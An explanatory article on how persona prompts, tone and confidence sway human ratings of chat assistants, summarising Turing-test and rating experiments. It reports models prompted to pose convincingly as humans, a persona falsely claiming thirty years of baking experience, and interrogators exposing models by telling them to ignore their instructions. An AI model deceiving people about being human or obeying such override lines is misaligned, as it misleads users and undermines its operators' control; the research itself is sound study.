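# How persona and style affect human ratings of chat assistants

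## What a preference rating measures, and how style can change it

A chat assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and requests in ordinary language. Many requests, such as those for a cover letter or for consolation, have no single correct answer, so developers and researchers ask people to rate the answers, and use the ratings to rank systems and train new ones. A preference rating is a person's judgement of how good an assistant's answer or conversation is, given as a score or as a choice between two. Raters respond to an answer's style as well as its content. A friendly or confident tone or a tidy bulleted list may raise a rating, so a system can score higher without giving more accurate or useful answers.

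A score grades one answer on its own. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study in which people set a chatbot's personality with sliders, used scores. After each task, participants rated on five-point scales how satisfied they were, how trustworthy they found the chatbot and how helpful its responses were.

A pairwise vote is a choice between two answers, or two conversations, shown side by side. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the public website that produced the best-known collection of such votes. A visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Chiang and colleagues chose votes over scores because they thought they were unlikely to get so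 many strangers to use the same grading scale. Two people who disagree about what deserves four stars may still agree on which of two answers is better. However, a vote doesn't record the strength of a preference, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one.

### From votes to strengths

The share of pairwise choices that a system wins is its win rate. On its own this is a poor measure of strength, since it depends on the opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns votes into one strength score per system. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

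P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Only the gap a − b matters, so analysts can set one system's score to zero and measure the others relative to it. If two systems have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred.

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, equals the gap a − b, so the gap can be calculated from a win rate. In the data of Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo won 75% of its 1,192 battles against Mixtral 8x7B. The odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. To convert the gap back to a win rate, exp(−1.10) is about 1/3, and 1/(1 + 1/3) is 75%.

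Gaps also add up along a chain of opponents. Mixtral won 58% of its battles against Llama 2 70B, a gap of about 0.32. Adding the two gaps gives 1.42, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 81% for GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 70B. The observed rate was 76%, but over only 141 battles, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. In practice, the analyst fits all the scores to all the votes at once, so a fitted gap may not exactly match any one pair's win rate.

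The same style advantage on the log-odds scale changes the win rate by different amounts, depending on how closely matched the two systems are. An advantage of 0.5 raises a system's win rate from 50% to 62% against an equal, but only from 90% to 94% against a much weaker system. Statistical corrections for style work on this scale by adding measured style differences to the gap between the two systems' ratings.

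### Content, style and persona

An answer's content is what it asserts, advises or does. Its style is how it expresses that content, including its length, layout, tone, confidence, emoji and formality. A persona is a consistent character that a system adopts, usually because a hidden instruction, called a persona prompt, specifies the character.

Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the fridge. A plain answer might be, "No. Bread goes stale faster in the fridge, because its starch recrystallises quickest just above freezing. Freeze what you won't eat in two days." A warm answer might be, "Great question! 🍞 Sadly, no: the starch recrystallises quickest just above freezing, so your loaf goes stale faster in there 😢 Pop whatever you won't eat in two days in the freezer!" These two answers differ only in style. A model answering as a master baker might say, "In thirty years at the oven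 I have never put a loaf in the fridge. The starch recrystallises quickest just above freezing. Slice it, freeze it, and bring back a day-old loaf with a few minutes in a hot oven." This answer changes the voice, but it also adds advice about slicing and reheating and falsely claims that the model has thirty years of baking experience.

Content and style partly overlap. "I am sure" and "I think" count as style here, but they are also claims about how likely the answer is to be right. Length is also partly a matter of content, because a longer answer usually contains more information.

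A persona can measurably change the substance of an answer as well as its style. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took requests in which real users had given a model a role, and compared eight models' answers with and without that role. One request was for a framework and Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model outlined a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it chose a technique for data in which septic patients are rare and another for explaining individual predictions. It also warned that the aggressive fluid treatment standard for sepsis can endanger patients with brain injuries. A preference for the second answer would therefore reflect more than its tone.

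The role also reduced strict compliance with checkable instructions, such as word counts and fixed closing phrases, by 17 to 30 percentage points across all eight models. A rule-based program scored compliance, so this result doesn't depend on a rater's taste. The gains are less certain. Expert depth rose by 18 to 20 points in four Qwen models but changed little in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model scored depth, though it agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Answers with a role also contained more unsupported specifics, such as statistics and named institutions, but this difference disappeared once Ji and colleagues adjusted for length.

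### Taste, inference and content change

A persona can raise a rating in at least three ways. The rater may like the style, may take it as a sign of something they haven't checked, such as accuracy, or may prefer the answer because the persona also changed its content.

Taste is the simplest of these. Some people enjoy a cheerful greeting and others want only the answer. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 volunteers, nearly all of them daily users of AI tools and most of them technical, how they judge a model's output. Correctness was the most common choice, at 92%, but 59% also chose clarity and 41% chose fit with their own way of working. Itzhak and colleagues point out that people who weigh these criteria differently can prefer different answers even when both are correct.

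Style can also affect a vote through inference. The warm answer about bread offers no more evidence on starch than the plain one, but a reader who does not know the chemistry may feel that it sounds right and vote on that feeling. Psychologists call the general pattern the halo effect, in which a general impression, or one salient quality, influences judgements of other qualities. Thorndike (1920) gave it the name. In a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations, he found that ratings of intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were so closely and evenly correlated that the raters seemed unable to judge the qualities separately.

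Correlated ratings alone are weak evidence, because clever employees may really be more reliable. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) made this objection to the later literature: researchers had not separated true halo from illusory halo, and should stop using indices of halo as outcome measures in applied work until they could. An experiment gets round the problem by changing the impression and holding the rated quality still. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, did so with 118 students and two filmed interviews of the same Belgian teacher, who came across as warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his physical appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold one found it irritating. His mannerisms and his accent also fared worse in the cold version. To check that the man himself looked the same, Nisbett and Wilson showed the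 films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both. (A silent film cannot settle whether his accent had changed.)

They also distinguished a weak halo, in which an impression fills in for qualities the rater knows little about, from a strong one, in which it changes how the rater judges qualities they can observe directly. Their result supports the strong form. The weak form is enough to distort ratings of chat assistants, since people often ask about things they cannot check.

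The clearest demonstration with language models is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a question and a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. For the same answer, some saw a long explanation, some a short one, and some only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants' estimates ranked the correct one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, but the weakness lies with the readers, most of whom lacked expertise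 in the subjects. Because participants estimated correctness, the experiment shows that people treat longer explanations as a sign of correctness, but not how much this would affect a preference vote.

Fluent prose may have the same effect. Drawing on psychology, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) that people tend to judge easily processed statements as true, so rating scales for factual accuracy also pick up fluency. They criticise the use of agreement-type rating scales to assess whether a model's answers are factually correct and complete, which they found in 9 of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals.

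Only inference is clearly an error, because a voter who concludes from the tone that the chemistry must be right is relying on irrelevant evidence. A voter who enjoys a cheerful tone makes no claim that could be false. A voter who rewards the baker's tip about reheating is responding to the answer's content, though the tip itself may be good or bad.

People can sometimes reasonably judge whether an answer is correct from how it is worded. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed their data, keeping only the cases in which the wording was about as confident as the model's internal probabilities, and found that people separated right from wrong answers better. A hedge that reflects those probabilities is therefore useful, but one that comes from a persona prompt tells people little about whether the answer is correct.

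### Why one vote cannot separate the routes

A vote for the baker over the plain answer is consistent with all three explanations, or with any mixture of them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the vote depends on the total gap between the systems, which doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. Suppose that, of the 1.10 gap in the example above, 0.6 came from better content and 0.5 from a more attractive manner. Voters would choose the stronger system 75% of the time, but only 65% of the time if both systems had equally attractive manners. If each system always wrote in its own manner, a thousand more votes would give a more precise estimate of the total gap but wouldn't separate the effect of content from that of manner.

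Asking voters whether style influenced them does not reliably reveal whether it did. Nisbett and Wilson asked some of their students whether how much they liked the teacher had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent, and most said it had not. They asked other students the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold teacher said these features had made them like him less, when the influence actually ran the other way.

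An overall score can also hide a change in content. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people in distress, with no persona, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default, but the friend agreed more often with the writer about who or what was to blame, while the therapist more often offered another way of seeing the situation. Two language models coded the replies and agreed substantially with clinically trained annotators on a sample of 60. When 94 lay adults rated the helpfulness of a smaller set of replies from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87 and the therapist 2.78, a difference well within the equivalence margin set in advance. The raters were reading replies to other people's troubles, which may have blunted their reactions.

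### Robustness as a counterfactual

A rating is robust to style if the rater would have given the same rating to the same content in a different style. If pairwise votes are robust to style, voters should split evenly between two answers that differ only in style, with log-odds of zero. Any consistent departure from zero measures how much style affects their votes.

The definition requires a comparison, which a single rating cannot provide. Reading one version can affect how a rater judges the other. Raters are also inconsistent. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again a short time later. Experimenters therefore show each of many people one version at random and compare the average ratings. They also have to keep the content fixed, which is hard to do with a persona prompt, as the sepsis example illustrates.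 Even in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which held the answer constant, the longer explanations could add reasons.

How much style should affect a rating depends on what the rating is for. If the aim is to learn whether people enjoy talking to an assistant, the rating should reflect style, because style is part of what they enjoy. In a rating meant to measure correctness, any effect of style is bias.

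Style should have some influence on ratings of usefulness, because clear layout helps a reader act on advice. But people can prefer something that they work less well with. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu for sorting categories, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu.

Many evaluations don't specify which of these they are meant to measure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes a single overall score as the standard method for judging open-ended text. Voters on Chatbot Arena only have to pick the better answer, so each voter decides what "better" means.

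## Turing-style tests with and without a persona

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game for deciding whether a machine could match human intellect. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and then decides which one is. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human. As in a pairwise vote, the interrogator chooses between two options, but the choice is about which is human rather than which is better. Experimenters can also measure how much a persona changes people's choices by running the same model with and without a persona prompt.

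In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested two models with and without a persona and found that they passed only when given the persona.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego (average age 21) and 158 paid participants from the website Prolific (average age 39). Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to chat with two witnesses, with the conversations side by side on a screen that looked like a messaging app. They then chose the witness they thought was human, gave their confidence and wrote down a reason. The 1,023 games left after exclusions had a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

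The two main machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two prompts. In the minimal prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game, a description of the interface, recent news, and facts the participants would all know, such as the pay for the Prolific study.

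The persona prompt included the same kind of background and added a character. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the wording used with Prolific workers. The model had to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, doesn't know much about the wider world and doesn't pretend to. It had to leave out full stops and apostrophes, keep most replies under five words and occasionally use slang such as "fr" and "ngl". The prompt therefore set the style of the messages and, by limiting what the character knew, some of their content.

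An instant reply would have given the machine away, so Jones and Bergen delayed every model's messages. The delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply to imitate typing, about 0.03 seconds per character of the previous message to imitate reading, and a random pause for thought. A 25-character reply to a 40-character question took roughly ten seconds. (Shorter replies arrived sooner, so the persona probably changed the rhythm of the conversation too.)

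There were also two baseline systems: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, here a script imitating a psychotherapist. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators. If they pick a machine as the human half the time, they may be unable to tell it from a person or they may just be guessing, and their ability to spot ELIZA would rule out the second explanation.

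### What the persona changed

The table gives the number of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
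| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games against real people with the persona and 36% without it. LLaMa won 56% with the persona and 38% without. The persona added about 37 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for LLaMa, and its effect on GPT-4.5 is also larger on the log-odds scale. It raised win rates in both groups of participants, by 42 and 33 points for GPT-4.5 and by 19 and 18 points for LLaMa.

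GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the human witnesses significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa with the persona did so only among Prolific workers; among undergraduates, its win rate did not differ significantly from 50%. Without the persona, both models fell significantly below 50% among undergraduates but not among Prolific workers. The lack of a significant difference among Prolific workers is weak evidence that they couldn't tell these models from humans, because each model played so few games. GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 53%.

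Interrogators in both groups identified the human against ELIZA well above chance, so they were paying attention. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not significantly outperform ELIZA in either group, although it is a far more capable system. A page of instructions was enough to change that result, so it doesn't mean the model was unable to write like a person. Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so.

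Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models in a pilot on their public website, and kept this persona and these two models because they did best. The main experiment used new games, so the selection did not inflate the 73%. But the 37-point gain comes from the most successful persona they had found, used with a model chosen for doing well. A typical persona might add much less, and some would probably make a model easier to spot.

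### Longer conversations

Because five minutes may be too short to detect a machine, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games, in which nobody could stop before 15 minutes. The median conversation with each witness had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 was judged human in 89 of 150 games (59%) and LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56%), while ELIZA was judged human in 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's result was only marginally significantly above 50% after correction for multiple tests, and LLaMa's did not differ significantly from 50%.

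This study shows that models with the persona can pass as human for 15 minutes. It did not test models without the persona, so it doesn't show whether the persona still makes a difference after that long. The persona might matter less in longer tests because interrogators find better questions, or more because they have more time to notice that a model without it is a machine.

LLaMa and ELIZA also played the five-minute game with Prolific workers, which allows a rough comparison. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Chance could explain either fall on its own, but both win rates fell, so extra time may help interrogators a little. GPT-5's win rate was lower than GPT-4.5's, but this is weak evidence about the effect of extra time because the model changed as well.

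In games with a five-minute limit, interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa but less accurate in longer games against ELIZA. They could decide when to stop and may have continued when they were unsure, so the length of a game may partly reflect how hard it was.

### What interrogators said they relied on

Most interrogators chatted. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk about the witness's day or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question that Turing had imagined. (A game could count under several headings.)

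Of the reasons judges gave for their decisions, 27% concerned linguistic style, such as typos or a human way of phrasing things, and another 23% concerned the course of the interaction, such as a witness dodging questions. Other judges reported little more than a feeling that one witness was the right choice.

Interrogators did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model abandon its instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. The most popular approaches were not especially effective. Of the reasons interrogators gave for their judgments, the most accurate concerned how directly a witness handled questions and gaps in a witness's knowledge. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy across the two groups.

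These reasons do not prove that style caused the choices. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a conceptual paper about AI copies of people, treats such self-reports from an earlier test as suggestive but not as proof of cause. Students in Nisbett and Wilson's study failed to notice how a teacher's warmth had affected their ratings. The comparison of win rates with and without the persona is much better evidence, because Jones and Bergen controlled what changed. But they changed the character, the wording and the professed ignorance together, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most.

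### Judging one witness or comparing two

Earlier studies mostly used a simpler, two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person or a machine. The biggest was an online game by AI21 Labs. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reported that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month, in two-minute chats. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall, 73% when their partner was human and 60% when it was a bot.

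Every bot in the game had a persona, with a name, an occupation and a temperament, so the results cannot show what a persona adds. They do show which styles players associated with humans. Players correctly identified vulgar bots only 52% of the time. They recognised rude humans as human 87% of the time, but overly polite humans only 69% of the time. These are correlations, and rude players may have differed from polite ones in other ways.

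Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, compared many prompts in a public two-party test. GPT-4's pass rate, the share of games in which interrogators judged it human, ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt. The 6% comes from only 18 games, because the website sent more players to the prompts that were already doing well. The best prompt, which described a young, sassy and careless typist, reached 50% over 855 games, and another reached 31% over 446, which is a more reliable comparison. Human witnesses passed 66% of the time and ELIZA 22%.

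For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen adapted the best prompt from their earlier work and ran a controlled experiment with 500 Prolific workers. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. *Identity from the Outside* describes the persona prompt as the decisive variable in this experiment, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had the persona throughout, so the experiment could not isolate the persona's effect.

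The 2024 figures also show why comparing two witnesses is a stricter test. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the 50% that Jones and Bergen had set in advance as the standard for passing. Yet interrogators judged real people human significantly more often, so they could still partly tell the two apart. When interrogators must choose between a person and a machine, the machine can only win if the person loses, so a machine that wins half its games has been judged human as often as the people it played against.

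An interrogator who judges a single witness also has no real person for comparison and must rely on an idea of how people write. Interrogators don't know how many of the witnesses are machines either. Someone who expects mostly machines may call nearly everyone a machine, and participants in the 2023 test did lean that way. In a three-party test, the interrogator compares one human with one machine, so being equally suspicious of both doesn't bias the choice. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party tests in which interrogators identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time.

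*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass on the three-party test in Finnish, adding to the earlier result in English. The study had 66 registered participants, and each person judged and answered at the same time.

A harder version tests whether a machine can pass as a particular person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) call this the Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?*. The interrogator chats with someone they know and with an impersonator of that person, and must tell them apart. In ten groups of three friends, interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, so even friends found it difficult. Wellyanto and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to impersonate one of the authors, giving it a personality test, a short autobiography and relevant extracts from ten years of his private messages. His friends did not know that an AI was playing. They chose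 the AI over a human friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the AI in 13 of 20.

None of these results differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues base few conclusions on them. The friends' comments are more informative. Five of the seven who mistook the AI for the author said they had relied on his writing style. Others noticed that the AI overdid that style, with too many emoji and the same opening phrase three times, so a persona can have the right features and still fail by overusing them.

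### Does the persona win by superficial tricks?

An obvious objection to the 73% is that the persona merely disguised the model. Language models usually write long, well-punctuated answers and know a great deal. If a model drops its full stops and claims to know little, interrogators may judge it human just because the usual signs of a machine are missing. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* made this objection, saying that the model had passed by pretending to be dumber.

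The article overstates the disguise by quoting a prompt with instructions to misspell words, though the objection doesn't depend on typos. That prompt matches the best one from the 2023 test. The character and style instructions that Jones and Bergen printed in 2025 ask for missing punctuation, short replies and limited knowledge, but not for misspellings or bad arithmetic.

Jones and Bergen accept that the objection about tricks has some force, since interrogators cited style so often. They reply that a model might fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed by tricks alone, because every game compares it with a real person. In 2025 they wrote that the machine must appear "more human than each real person it is compared to". In 2026 they changed this to "more human than half of the real people". The later wording is more accurate, as GPT-4.5 lost 69 of its 254 games with the persona.

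The reply answers one form of the objection. A persona that only made interrogators willing to call almost anyone human could have raised the pass rate in a two-party test, but it would not have won a direct comparison with a real person. Interrogators also could not have chosen GPT-4.5 73% of the time by guessing. Its messages must have seemed more human to them than the real person's did.

Interrogators may still have chosen GPT-4.5 for superficial reasons, since people can base a comparison on a superficial feature just as they can a single judgement. An interrogator who thinks that people type carelessly and machines type neatly will pick the careless witness as the human, even when the neat one is the person. Each of GPT-4.5's wins could have happened this way.

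A win rate well above 50% gives some support to the objection. A model that imitated the participants perfectly would win half its games. To win 73%, GPT-4.5 had to fit the interrogators' idea of a human better than most humans did, perhaps by exaggerating features they look for. Jones and Bergen accept much of this. They write that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and that human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played the quiet 19-year-old. The human witnesses were not given a character to play, so the experiment did not compare them with the model on equal terms.

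There is some direct evidence that surface features matter. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen compared prompts that differed only in how many spelling and grammar errors they told GPT-4 to make. In the prompt that did best overall, going from few errors to some raised the pass rate from 35% of 57 games to 50% of 854. In another, going from none to few raised it from 20% to 24%, with 90 games each, a difference that chance could easily produce. The website was still favouring successful prompts, so the comparison was less clean than a randomised one. Spelling was also clearly not the only thing that mattered, since lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had an equally large effect on the best prompt, reducing its pass rate to 30% over 80 games.

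Making the persona more informal did not always help. Jones and Bergen created their best prompt by making an earlier one slightly less informal, and its pass rate was 50%, compared with 39% for the earlier prompt. Interrogators in that test often gave forced slang or excessive informality as a reason for calling a witness a machine. In the 2026 experiment, GPT-4.5 had a much higher pass rate than LLaMa with the same persona. Some of that difference may reflect better conversation, with more fitting jokes and more plausible answers to odd questions, though GPT-4.5 may simply have followed the style instructions more closely.

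The reply rules out mere leniency, but Jones and Bergen's design does not establish their claim that tricks alone cannot win a direct comparison. They could test this claim by giving the human witnesses the same persona, or by using software to remove capitals and punctuation from both witnesses' messages. If GPT-4.5 still won about 73% of its games, missing capitals and punctuation could not explain its success.

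### From "which one is human?" to "which one is better?"

Whether the tricks were superficial matters less for ratings of chat assistants, because raters may respond to superficial features too. The experiment shows that a persona prompt can roughly double the rate at which people choose a model as the human, so choices between two conversations can be very sensitive to persona. It does not show that people prefer the persona, because nobody asked them which witness they liked or found more useful.

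A style that makes a model seem human can easily make it a worse assistant in users' eyes. Ignorance and curt replies helped the model pass as a teenager, but someone asking how to store bread would probably rate "nah freeze it" below an answer that explained why. Players of *Human or Not?* associated rudeness with people and politeness with machines, but few users would choose an assistant because it was rude. The size of the effect in these tests doesn't carry over to assistant ratings either. Interrogators were looking for signs of a machine and had no problem of their own to solve, so they had good reason to study how each witness wrote. A person who wants working code may pay much less attention to tone.

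Style is also legitimate evidence in a Turing test, though it usually is not in a rating of factual accuracy. People and machines tend to write differently, so punctuation is a relevant clue for an interrogator, even if the persona has made it misleading. The persona also changed what the model said, so the 37-point effect cannot be divided between interrogators' taste, their inferences from style, and the change in content.

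Comparing models under a single prompt can be misleading, and that lesson does carry over. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed as human at similar rates, 36% and 38%, but with the persona, GPT-4.5 led by 17 points.

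## Experiments that change tone, confidence or format

Hidden instructions can also affect how good people think an answer is and whether they notice its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested both effects in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first examined which errors lower an answer's overall score. They then told models to sound more or less assertive, or to use more or less complex language, and compared how people rated the results.

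### Which errors lower an overall score

The requests came from three datasets and asked for summaries of news articles, sales descriptions based on product specifications, and answers to how-to questions from wikiHow. Four language models answered them, and the datasets' reference answers made a fifth set, giving 900 answers in all. Workers from Prolific saw the answers two at a time. One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten errors each answer contained.

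The ten errors were harmful content, faulty grammar or spelling, exceeding a chatbot's scope (for example, by offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring format or length requirements, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. An answer is inconsistent with the request if it misrepresents information in the request, such as when a summary changes a figure from the article.

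Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score, using Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. The other four types were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to, say, harmful answers.

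The low weight for factual errors more likely means that many people didn't notice them than that people don't care much about them. The error labels were also unreliable. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, workers scored 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, and random labeling mistakes make an error's weight look smaller than it is. The regression therefore can't show how far a score would fall if the rater knew the answer was wrong.

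To check the workers' attention, some requests were paired with an answer the same model had written for a different request, so a worker might see a question about gin above an answer about bicycle repair. Workers scored the mismatched answer lower than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They also marked mismatched answers as less relevant and less consistent with the request.

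However, workers also marked answers paired with the wrong request as less factual and more self-contradictory. The mismatch doesn't make an answer less true, and the instructions had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. This looks like a halo effect. It appeared for factual accuracy, which takes work to check, but not for repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easy to see on the page.

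### Confident answers and missed errors

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used four hidden instructions to vary the model's style: answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well; be cautious, defensive and uncertain; use long words and technical terms, like an expert; or use short words, as if speaking to a child. They also included a baseline with no such instruction, which made five versions and 1,500 answers in total.

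Separate groups of workers rated the answers' quality, their errors, and their assertiveness and complexity. An instruction might also change how many errors an answer actually contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that the workers and the researchers marked as containing an error.

| Instruction | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, workers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
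|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers missed most of the factual errors in every version except the cautious one. They thought the assertive answers had the fewest and the cautious ones the most, but the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors workers reported.

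The researchers' percentages are based on few answers. With 300 examples split among five versions, each version had about 60, so 24.6% and 12.5% correspond to roughly 14 and 6 answers. The gap between workers and researchers was 16 points with no instruction and 22 with the assertive one, a 6-point difference that could easily be chance. The gap for the cautious answers was only 5 points, and that contrast is less likely to be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

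Assertive and complex answers got slightly higher quality scores than the baseline, and cautious answers got the lowest scores. Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness could raise quality scores, but people may also think a good answer sounds more assertive.

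The wording of the rating form is another reason for caution. Workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. Good answers tend to be persuasive, so scores on this scale would rise with quality even if confidence had no effect on raters. The 0.68 therefore doesn't measure how much a confident tone raises a rating.

The instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and it tended to make answers shorter, with fewer factual claims that could be wrong. When someone asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, it said that it didn't know much about sloe gin, explained how ordinary gin is distilled and suggested asking a friend. A worker who gave the second answer a low score may have disliked its hesitant tone, but the answer also lacked the recipe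 the user had asked for.

Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison of errors, and report that including them made little difference to the conclusions. Leaving them out could still skew the comparison, because the requests that a cautious model still answers may be easier. This matters more for the low quality scores, which may reflect worse content as well as tone, than for the finding about missed errors, which compares the workers' labels with the researchers' within each version.

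Other experiments suggest that sounding more confident doesn't always please people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Why Bother Me Again?*, which tests how well AI agents remember the way users like to be helped. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people playing a word game with advice from a GPT model were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained extra hedges or extra expressions of certainty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with search answers, hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's confidence in the model's answers and made their own answers more accurate. A rating based on trust would therefore have favoured the answers without hedges, even though they helped people less.

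### A friendly guide and a curt one

Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, had people use a chatbot to complete a task, which gave them a stake in its answers that workers scoring other people's requests don't have. Participants imagined they had just arrived at the main station of an unfamiliar capital without their phone or documents. They had eight minutes to find their embassy on a map. A chatbot called NAVI, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave directions along a fixed route. It was warm, polite and encouraging for 155 people, and brief and businesslike for 157. Another 158 had no chatbot and clicked through written directions. All 470 lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language.

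Afterwards, the people who had used NAVI answered 19 questions about their satisfaction with the conversation, for a total score between 19 and 133. The friendly version averaged 101.9 and the direct one 95.9, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Style explained only about 3% of the variation between people. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen user of the friendly version would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the direct one about 60% of the time.

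Users of the friendly version also did better at the task. About 76% of them picked the right building, compared with 62% of the direct version's users. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 4 to 24 percentage points.

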